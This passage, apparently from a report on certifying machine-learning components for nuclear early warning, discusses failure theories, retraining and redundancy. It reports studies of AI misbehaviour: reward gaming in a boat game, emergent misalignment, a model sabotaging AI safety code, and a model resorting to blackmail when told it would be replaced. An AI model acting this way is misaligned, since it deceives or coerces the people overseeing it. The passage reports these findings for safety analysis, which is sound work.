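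The theory explains failures better when they come from working conditions. Abrams reports that single-vehicle truck accidents were eight times as common near 5 a.m. as at other times of day. He also describes submarine crews who lived on an 18-hour day, with six hours of work followed by twelve off. The body can adjust to a shift of only an hour or two each day, and the crews suffered from insomnia, emotional disturbance and poor coordination. A commander can predict these symptoms, recognise them, treat them by changing the rota, and tell that they have passed when the crew sleeps properly again.

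The theory of why people fail is useful for groups and conditions, fairly good for common problems such as drug abuse, and poor at finding the rare person who does something terrible. It would be unfair to hold a theory of why models fail to a higher standard.

### Measuring what affects a model

Conditions affect component A's error rate, just as drink and fatigue affect a person's. Its owners can measure these effects directly, through experiments that nobody could run on frightened officers. They could run A on a set of clear records and again on the same records with added sensor noise. If the error rate rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent, the multiplier for noise is 20. They can test combinations of conditions in the same way, without having to assume that the multipliers are independent.

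Those measurements apply only to A, though. Psychologists can apply their findings to next year's officers because people's bodies and minds work in much the same way, but networks built the same way can behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They did about equally well on ordinary tests but behaved differently under harsher conditions. Another classifier with A's design and training data might therefore have a noise multiplier of 3 or 50.

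The owners also have to think of a condition before they can measure its effect. With a causal theory, they would know which conditions to suspect.

### Shortcut learning

A network learns whatever helps it give the right answers in training, which may not be what its makers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass around them and fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

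Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1 per cent from the other. The network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from, so it could do well without learning much about lungs.

They measured performance by AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospital systems, but only 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking the images by hospital system alone scored 0.861 on the combined data from the first two.

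Component A could easily make the same mistake, because its examples of nuclear attacks would be simulated, while its examples of gas flares and forest fires would come from real satellite data. If it learned to label some trace of the simulator "missile launch", it would do very well in tests that use the same simulator but might miss a real attack.

This theory does quite well on prediction, because the owners can look for any feature of the training data that goes together with a label by accident. They can then screen for a suspected shortcut by separating the feature from the label. In A's case, they would run natural sources through the simulator and see whether A still classified them as natural. They can treat the problem by adding such records to the training data and retraining. But a good result afterwards shows only that A no longer relies on that shortcut. It may rely on another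 that nobody has suspected, so the last test is the hardest to pass.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain that many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each of the others by 0.01. Each change raises the total by 0.001, so together they raise it by 10. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the total would typically move by about 0.1.

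Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the deeper cause is faint patterns in images that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. To test this, they altered each picture in a training set so that an existing network misclassified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it with that class. Almost every label in the new set looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set nevertheless classified about 63 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, where guessing would have scored 10 per cent. It must have learned useful patterns that people couldn't see.

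This is a good causal theory in one sense, because it explains why an attack on one network often works on another that has learned the same patterns. But it is nearly useless for screening, because it predicts that almost any network without special defences is vulnerable, much as a theory might predict that every officer will get tired. Engineers can treat the weakness by training on altered examples, which helps but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A proof of local robustness can show that the weakness is gone near one record, but not near every record that A might receive.

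### Rewarding the wrong thing

Training pushes a network toward whatever its makers measure, and the measure may leave out part of what they want. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, yet on average the program scored 20 per cent more than human players.

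For Component B, which summarises intelligence, people might compare pairs of summaries and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If busy raters like confident summaries and rarely check the sources, B will learn to leave out reports that cast doubt on its conclusions.

The theory of reward misspecification predicts that a capable model will exploit a gap between the measure and the aim, but not where that gap is, and the makers would already have closed any gap they knew about. Screening is easier after training, when testers can look for bad summaries by B that earn high ratings. The obvious treatment is to improve the ratings, but being sure that this had worked would require a measure of good summaries with no gaps of its own, and none exists for B.

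### Emergent misalignment

The theories so far explain mistakes in the task a model learned. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour almost everywhere else. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

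On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20 per cent of the time. Some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no hostile answers.

A control experiment helped to narrow down the cause. Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. A model fine-tuned on these examples didn't become hostile, so the code alone was not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the original examples showed an assistant quietly harming the person it was helping.

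This closely resembles how the PRP treats a security violation, which counts against an officer because of what it suggests about character. Betley and colleagues did not explain what had changed inside the model, but others began studying that question within months.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the numbers inside a language model into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

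They compared the features before and after the harmful fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", had become more active. It normally responded to text such as quotations from morally dubious characters. Artificially strengthening it in a healthy model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the answers. These interventions are much better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

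Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, a study that involved Anthropic, automated the search for such traits. Given a description of a trait, such as "evil", their method prompts a model to show it and then to show its opposite, and averages the model's internal activations in each case. The persona vector is the difference:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

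A model's position along v is then a rough measure of the trait. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on many data sets and looked at evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The shift along each vector correlated with the change in behaviour at between 0.76 and 0.97, accounting for 58 to 94 per cent of the variation. They could also use the vectors to flag data likely to cause a problem before training on it. The PRP can hardly screen an officer's future experiences in this way.

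It is again hard to know when the problem has passed. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a model that was given documents about how to cheat on programming tasks, and then learned to cheat on some of the tasks Anthropic actually uses for training. It also became misaligned in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for an AI safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

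Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own, so an examiner who only talked to it would have missed the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This fits the control experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which having the user ask for insecure code also removed the harmful effect.

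### Stress-like states and drift

Two studies from 2026 come closer still to the PRP's idea of a person under strain. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers looked for internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to words for emotions. They tested whether these patterns affect behaviour, using a fictional scenario in which the model learns it is about to be replaced and has compromising information about the person responsible.

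An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of cases. The rate rose when researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate" and fell when they strengthened the one for "calm". The experiment doesn't address whether the model feels anything. For a certifier, these patterns work like performance-shaping factors, except that the researchers can turn them up and down. But the result comes from one model, and Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves this way.

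In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues compared three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations while it played 275 roles. In all three, the activations varied mainly with how closely the role resembled the model's usual helpful assistant. Long conversations about the model's own nature, or with emotionally vulnerable users, tended to move the model away from that role, and harmful answers became more likely as it moved.

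The researchers then kept the activations within their normal range in that direction. This cut harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around the safety training by half or more, with little loss of ability. Component B's owners might be able to monitor the same quantity and withdraw B from service when it drifts, much as a certifying official suspends an officer. But the study doesn't show that such drift makes a model leave important reports out of a summary, the failure a commander would worry about most.

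### Is a usable theory forming?

There is a reasonable case that a causal theory of model failure exists. Researchers have found emergent misalignment in models from several companies, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction associated with it from one fine-tuned model and used it to suppress the behaviour in others that had learned from different harmful data. Researchers can also add a suspected cause to a model, remove it and measure the result each time. The PRP cannot run such experiments on people, for example by giving an officer a gambling debt.

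Findings about one model don't yet carry over well to others, which counts against saying that models have such a theory. Soligo and colleagues studied models that were all fine-tuned from the same original model. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three models, but they had to locate it separately in each. By contrast, a certifying official can apply what doctors know about alcohol to an officer whom no researcher has studied.

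The tools are also less dependable than the best results suggest. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and made such work a lower priority. That same year, Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These results may have improved since, but a certifier would also need to understand the model's behavior on the remaining prompts.

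Most of these studies also start with a trait that researchers can already name, such as "evil" or "desperate". A model might fail because of a pattern that no one has named. A backdoor would be an especially difficult case because its feature could stay inactive until the trigger appeared.

On the present evidence, the second view is closer to the truth for nuclear use. The new work offers predictions, screening and treatments that sometimes work, and the treatments rest on better experiments than some of SPAR-H's multipliers do. But a certifier can't yet use it to confirm that a fault has gone for good. By the standard the PRP applies to flashbacks, that uncertainty would be a reason to keep Component B out of any post where the fault could do serious harm.

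Interpretability research on personas is of little use for Component A, because a classifier with four possible labels has no role to drift from. Its owners have to rely mainly on the theory of shortcuts and on guessing which ones A might have found. They can test each guess, so they would be in a better position than an official who wonders why a sailor with a clean record killed two people. But the official knows that drink, debt and lack of sleep will affect the next sailor in the same ways, whereas A's owners can't assume that the next classifier will have learned the same shortcuts.

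## Is a retrained model still the one that was certified?

The next classifier may be Component A after retraining. Its owners might add recordings of a new missile, run the training program again, and get a file with the same name and design but entirely different parameters. They would like to keep relying on the evidence they gathered for the old version.

The PRP lets officers keep much of their certification when they move to another nuclear post. They have a new interview, but the Department of Defense doesn't require their medical and personnel records to be screened again if both posts come under the same reviewing official. The five-yearly reinvestigation comes early only if the officer has been out of service for more than 24 months or the certifying official learns something seriously damaging. These rules assume that a reliable person will probably still be reliable a few months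 later. They also assume that learning is mostly safe, since nobody expects an officer who learns to recognise a new missile to forget what the old ones look like.

### What a hash can identify

Unlike an officer, a frozen model does not change, and its owners can check this by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short number that a standard program calculates from the whole file. The widely used SHA-256 produces one that is 256 binary digits long. Changing a single parameter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. A certifier can record the hash on the day of approval, and the warning centre's computer can recalculate it each time it loads the model.

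The hash shows that something has changed but not how much the change matters, because a harmless change of file format alters it as much as complete retraining does. It also covers only the files used to calculate it. If someone rewrites Component B's standing instructions, the hash of its parameters stays the same, although its summaries may change. A certificate would therefore need to list hashes for everything the owners save for an exact replay, including the software and the instructions.

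### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose A's owners run both versions on 100,000 records. The old version makes 1,000 errors and the new one makes 800. Both versions get 500 of the same records wrong, so the new version's other 300 errors are negative flips.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 98,700 | 300 |
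| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 |

The new version corrects 500 of the old version's errors and gets 300 cases wrong that the old version got right. That is 200 fewer errors overall, but an officer who has learned when to trust the old version will now be wrong about those 300 cases.

Those 300 may also be the ones that matter. If 1,000 of the records show missile launches, the old version might have missed 20 of them and the new one 80. Total errors would still fall from 1,000 to 800 if the new version did better on gas flares and forest fires.

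In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) measured negative flips in image classifiers, which are pictures that the old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. They compared two networks with the same design and training photographs but different random starting values. Both were right 78.3 per cent of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the pictures. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would change about one picture in 19 from right to wrong without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with one of these two caused negative flips on 3 per cent of the pictures.

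Yan and colleagues then tried to train the new version to keep the old one's correct answers. Their method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual loss function:

loss = ordinary loss + (α + βc) × D

Here D is the distance between the two versions' outputs for a training example, and c is 1 if the old version got that example right and 0 if it didn't. Engineers choose α and β. With a large β, the penalty for differing from the old version is greatest on the examples the old version got right.

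When a smaller network was retrained, this method cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent of all pictures and left the error rate almost unchanged. Giving extra weight to the examples the old version got right worked much less well, and on a second collection of photographs it made the results worse. Averaging the outputs of several networks in each version cut flips to 1.70 per cent but needed about 16 times as many parameters, and only keeping the old model is certain to prevent flips entirely.

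*ELODI* (2022), another study of image classifiers, notes that flips typically include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence, which an officer may be less likely to double-check than borderline cases. Flips are also most likely when engineers add new categories, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). A's owners might well want to add a fifth label, "test data", after reading about the simulated attack that reached NORAD's displays in 1979. This would be a sensible improvement, but it could cause A to misclassify inputs it used to get right.

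### Updates to language models

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips in real updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They report flips as a share of the cases the old version got right, whereas Yan and colleagues used a share of all cases, so the same number of flips gives a higher percentage in Sheng and Lu's results. The table shows some of these results.

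| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | School mathematics | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Programming | +6.1 | 12 of 115 (10.4%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Multiple choice | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Multiple choice | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) |

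The multiple-choice figures overstate the problem. The questions usually have ten options, and these models answered well under half of them correctly, so some of the old version's right answers were lucky guesses that a new version would be unlikely to repeat. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, luck could account for roughly half of the 365 flips between the two Qwen models and about three-quarters of those between the two Llama models. Luck is a poor explanation for the mathematics results, because a model is unlikely to guess an answer such as 7,425. Even so, one in 39 of the strongest old version's right answers in mathematics became wrong in the new version.

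Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, dealt with luck by asking each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. He borrowed a test that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed:

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / S

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of right answers from the old and new versions, and S is the typical size of a difference due to chance. A question counts as changed if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy improved on 306 questions and fell on 254, although overall accuracy rose by only 2.8 points.

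His threshold is rather low, because it counts a fall from seven right answers in ten to five as a change, and that could easily be chance. But half of the changed questions shifted by at least 0.9, for example from nine right answers in ten to none, which is unlikely to be chance. The losses were also concentrated in particular subjects. Qwen 3 got worse at law and Llama 3.1 got worse at physics, but neither loss was visible in the overall score. An update to B might similarly improve most summaries but make the ones about submarines worse.

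Testing each question once, as most flip counts do, would have missed 42 per cent of the questions that changed between the two Llama versions. According to Cacioli's test, a quarter of the changes it found were due to chance.

These models are small, and a commercial model good enough for B might lose fewer right answers. But larger models also change. Cacioli cites earlier research in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent between March and June 2023.

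Sheng and Lu also looked for signs of which correct answers an update was likely to make wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence predicted this well if they already knew which answers the old version had right. Without that knowledge, it was only slightly better than guessing, and no other signal worked across all tasks and updates. When they sent the riskiest 10 per cent of questions back to the old version, only one of the three updates they tried became clearly more accurate, because the old version also got some of those questions wrong.

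### Equal scores, different models

Counting negative flips compares two versions only on the cases testers have, and the versions may differ more on other cases. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences between networks with equal test scores. Their networks for grading eye scans, for example, diverged on images from an unfamiliar type of camera. The researchers called the cause underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test score leave many different models equally acceptable, and the random numbers used in training determine which one the engineers get.

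For A, the equivalent would be a new satellite. Its owners could train ten versions that all score 99 per cent on existing recordings, but they couldn't tell from those scores which versions would work with the new sensor. A certificate that approved only the training data, the program and the passing score would cover all ten, including any that fail on the new satellite, so the certifier has to approve one particular file.

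Researchers have since examined the same effect in language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates it with two versions of a model, fine-tuned with different random numbers, that both score 60 per cent but share only 20 per cent of their predictions. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained language models of five sizes from scratch, using nine new sets of random numbers for each size. The 45 new runs let them identify outliers, which developed differently from other runs of the same size. A developer who trains only once can't know whether that run was an outlier.

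*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far models trained with different random numbers disagreed about the next word. As training went on, the models became more alike, then sharply less alike, then slowly more alike again, though this last stage was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words that carry content. Intelligence summaries depend heavily on rare and content words, such as the names of places and weapons.

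### Smaller changes

Owners may change a certified model by fine-tuning it, which starts from the certified parameters and uses little data. The experiments on emergent misalignment show that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can alter behaviour far outside their subject. The size of the training set is therefore a poor guide to how much of the certification evidence the owners need to renew.

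Compression stores each parameter with fewer digits, so that the model fits on a smaller computer or runs faster. If the computer can store only multiples of 0.05, for example, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 0.15. Each rounding error is small, but a model has millions or billions of parameters, and the errors can change a close decision. Cacioli ran all his models in a compressed format and left open whether their answers to individual questions would be the same in another format. If engineers test the full model and install a compressed one, they have not tested the model the officers will use.

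Someone can change B's summaries without changing the model. B searches an archive through a retriever, a program that chooses which documents B receives. *RAGFlip* (2026) studies the effects of replacing one retriever with another, and cites earlier research in which average results improved while results on some individual queries got worse. If the new retriever misses the only report of a troop movement, B's summary will omit the movement, but B's hash will still match the certificate. Sheng and Lu expect that changes to a model's instructions or the software around it can cause similar losses.

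Even making a model more cautious can lose correct answers. If A's owners let it answer "unsure" when its confidence is low, it may do so in cases it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) treats each such case as a loss and sets the threshold for abstaining to limit these losses. For A, an "unsure" about a missile launch is much worse than one about a gas flare, because each takes up a minute of an officer's time and the officer may not have a minute to spare during a launch.

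### Evidence that can carry over

Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, offer a formal way to assess how much trust in a model carries over to a new version. They count a system as a copy of another if its makers have replaced either the training data or the learning algorithm. In their example, a bank has a model that scores loan applicants and makes two copies of it, one trained on the same data with different settings and the other trained on data from a local branch.

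They describe each model by the probabilities it assigns to specific outcomes, such as a 27-year-old woman with a given marital status and ethnicity getting a loan. They compare the original's probabilities with the copy's. A copy may be justifiably, equally, weakly or almost trustworthy, depending on how many of the original's outputs it preserves and how closely. These judgements apply to particular inputs, so a copy could be trustworthy for one group of applicants and not for another. That suits A well, because its owners care much more about some labels than others.

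Earlier work that they cite gives a result less welcome to owners. An inexact copy, which lacks some of the original's properties, violates any safety requirement that the original violates, but may not satisfy those that the original satisfies.

Ceragioli and Primiero also consider copies of copies. Suppose a certifier accepts each new version of A if its probabilities are within 0.02 of the previous version's. After ten updates, the probabilities could differ by 0.2 from those of the fully examined version, even though every update passed. Comparing each version with the original as well as with its predecessor is safer.

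A simple inequality does let some evidence carry over. If e₁ is the old version's error rate, e₂ the new version's, and d the share of cases on which they give different answers, then

e₂ ≤ e₁ + d

because wherever the new version is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagreed. The owners don't need labels to measure d. They can run both versions on millions of unlabelled recordings and count the differences. If a compressed version of A gives the same label as the original on 3 million different records, the zero-failure bound puts d below about one in a million for records of that kind, and the original's error rate carries over almost intact. After full retraining d may be closer to the 10 per cent that Yan and colleagues found, and the inequality is useless.

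Counting the records on which the old and new versions disagree still helps after retraining. In the example of 100,000 records, there are between 800 and 1,300 of these, depending on how often the versions make the same mistake on the 500 they both get wrong. Analysts can find every negative flip by checking only the records on which the versions disagree.

The old false alarms that A's owners save for replay could go into a regression suite, a fixed collection of cases that every new version must pass before it enters service. The suite would also include simulated launches of every known type. Running it takes seconds, whereas nobody could repeat an officer's whole training and probation after each refresher course. This removes much of the disadvantage of retraining, because the owners can reproduce evidence from automatic tests with little effort. B's owners can't reproduce their evidence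 this way, because new people would have to read the new summaries.

A test suite loses its value if engineers keep retraining a model until a version passes. Suppose a bad version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the engineers train 20 bad versions with different random seeds, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Certifiers should limit the number of attempts or keep some test cases hidden from the engineers.

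*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract for every component, with assumptions about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, to avoid repeating the assurance of the whole system after each update. If a new version meets the same contract, engineers need to renew only the evidence that depended on the part they changed. For A, they could quickly confirm that the new version still returns one of four labels within a second. There is no equally precise guarantee for recognising launches, so they would have to renew that evidence every time.

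If an update goes wrong, the owners can reload the old file and check its hash, whereas a commander can't return an officer to last year's state of mind. But someone has to notice the fault first. Officers would soon notice extra false alarms, but they might not discover for years that the model could no longer recognise one type of missile. The old version must also still work with the rest of the system, which it may not if the satellite's data format has changed. B's owners need their own copy of the model, since a supplier that runs it for them might withdraw the old version.

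Zheng and colleagues describe another fallback, in which a monitor hands control to a simple, verified program when relying on the learned one is no longer justified. A drone can hover or abort its landing, but a warning centre has no equally safe state, because giving no warning is also dangerous. If A is unavailable, the centre's officers have to read the raw data themselves, so they would need regular practice doing so.

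### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has faced a similar problem with software that reads scans or monitors patients. A manufacturer that had to apply again after every significant retraining might leave a poor model in use for longer than it should. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes before they happen, through a predetermined change control plan. The process works as follows:

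1. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, specifically enough for the FDA to assess them.
2. It writes a protocol for making them. This covers how it will manage the data, retrain the model, evaluate the result against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
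5. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the new version meets the criteria. Changes outside the plan go through the normal rules, which may require a new application.

The PRP's rule about transfers similarly specifies in advance what officials need to check again. A plan for Component A might allow yearly retraining on new peacetime recordings, provided the design and the four labels stay the same. The retrained model might be required to have no negative flips on a set of simulated launches and fewer than one in 1,000 on everything else. Adding a "test data" label would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

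Such a plan would work best for false alarms, because A's owners usually find out what caused a suspicious reading, much as a hospital often finds out whether a patient had the disease. For missed launches, the plan could only specify more tests on the same simulator. A plan for B would have no criterion that a computer could use to check whether a summary is good.

### When a frozen model goes stale

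Owners could avoid most of this by never retraining. ONR's study for British nuclear regulation assumes that models stop learning before they enter service, because a model that keeps learning may become unsafe over time. However, a frozen model can't adapt to new surroundings.

The world around Component A changes even if A does not. Companies open new gas fields, sensors age, and other countries build missiles that no one has recorded. Suppose these changes cause A to mislabel another 150 records in every 100,000 each year. After two years, it mislabels 300 that it would have labelled correctly when new. The retraining in the earlier example also introduced 300 errors, but it corrected 500 others. In this sense a frozen model has negative flips too, but there is no update to draw attention to them.

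Zheng and colleagues argue that certification based only on a snapshot before deployment suits such systems badly. They would link each safety claim to its assumptions, so that when the world changes, people can tell which claims need new evidence. If a satellite's sensor degrades, for example, A's owners would have to redo the tests that depended on a healthy sensor, but not the proof that A always returns one of its four labels.

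A certificate for A should therefore have an expiry date, as an officer's background investigation in effect does. Investigators recheck an officer after five years because the officer may have changed, whereas certifiers would recheck A, which is frozen, because the conditions it operates in may have changed. They could do part of this work monthly by running A on that month's new recordings. A new missile wouldn't appear in the recordings until somebody tested or fired one, so intelligence about foreign weapons programmes should also trigger a review.

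Component B can stay frozen for longer as facts change, because its owners can add new ones to the documents it processes instead of changing its parameters. They would still have to check that it correctly interprets reports full of names and abbreviations that didn't exist when it was trained.

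## Can two copies of a model replace a two-person team?

Once certifiers have approved a version of Component A, the early-warning classifier, its owners can install it twice and compare the two copies' labels. Nuclear forces already pair people in a similar way under the two-person rule. No one may act alone on a nuclear weapon or a critical nuclear control, and each member of the pair must know the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrong.

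The two-person rule guards against both mistakes and betrayal. A mistake goes unnoticed only if both people miss it, and a spy who wants to misuse a weapon has to recruit or overpower a second person. Both protections depend on two people seldom failing in the same way at the same time.

The PRP's ban on pairing two people with only interim certification seems designed to protect this assumption, though the Department of Defense gives no reason for the ban. Presumably, either person could have something in their past that investigators haven't found yet, and the ban ensures that at least one member of each team has been fully investigated. The remaining risk is fairly small, because even an interim candidate for a critical post must have passed an earlier investigation for Secret eligibility within the past five years or for Top Secret within the past ten.

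Two copies of A have exactly the same history. If A's certifiers overlooked something, they overlooked it in both.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) mention an aircraft that crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

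The beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate how much such causes matter. It assumes that a share β of each checker's failures come from a cause that affects both checkers, and that the rest are independent. If each checker misses a case with probability p, then

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The table gives the result for two checkers that each miss one case in 1,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both checkers miss |
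|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 per cent | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 per cent | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 per cent | 1 in 1,000 |

With a β of 10 per cent, both checkers miss a case about 100 times as often as independent checkers would. The pair still misses 90 per cent fewer cases than one checker alone. But adding more checkers would help almost not at all, because in this model the common cause affects all of them, so the probability that they all miss a case never falls below βp.

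Two copies of a frozen classifier give the same label when they receive the same input, so β, the share of errors they have in common, is 100 per cent and the second copy catches none of the first one's mistakes. A second copy on a separate computer can still help if the first computer breaks down. In June 1980, when a faulty chip put false missile counts on displays at Strategic Air Command, a second computer with a working chip would have shown different numbers.

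Even independent checkers reduce only one kind of error at a time. Suppose two different classifiers each miss one launch in 1,000 and raise a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000. If the warning centre raises an alert only when both report a launch, false alarms fall to one in a million, but missed launches rise to about two in 1,000 because either classifier can block the alert. If one report is enough, missed launches fall to one in a million and false alarms rise to about two in 1,000. Two copies of A avoid this trade-off only because they behave like a single classifier, so adding the second copy changes neither error rate.

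Component B, which summarises intelligence, chooses its words partly at random, so two copies may produce different summaries. If B omits an important report from 3 per cent of its summaries of the same documents, both copies would omit it only 0.09 per cent of the time. But if B has learned to treat that kind of source as unimportant and omits the report 97 per cent of the time, both copies would omit it 94 per cent of the time.

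Adding more copies sharpens this contrast. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports that when many samples from one model vote on an answer, the vote settles on that model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Voting can still pick the right answer when most samples are wrong, provided the right answers agree and the wrong ones are scattered. Summaries might sometimes meet that condition, since there are many ways to get a summary wrong, but someone would have to decide which summaries count as the same answer.

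### Programs that different people wrote

The owners could instead pair A with a different classifier. Software engineers had the same idea decades ago and called it N-version programming. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 cases will fail together once in a million cases if their failures are independent.

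Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students to work separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

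The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested thoroughly. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed on only 71 of the million cases, and two of the Californian programs failed on all 71. Either of those two would have been useless as a partner for the Virginia program, even though different people had written the programs in different states.

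The programmers had made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the problem. For example, a program could check whether three radar points lay in a straight line by calculating the angle they formed at one of the points. If the points are in line, that angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The researchers had already removed ambiguities from the specification, so they blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than the instructions.

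The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little work experience, although the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The original paper warned that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that the method never works, and advised against relying on them where lives are at stake until there was more evidence.

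In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They asked 23 models from several companies to write the program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

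Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points are nearly in a line. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' systems, although none of the accepted programs from OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, failed.

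Combining programs still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting a little, because one bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the average would have been about 173. But outvoting an unusually bad member is a good reason to have a group, and no group of three failed more than 419 times, while the worst single program failed 10,469 times.

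### Different models, similar mistakes

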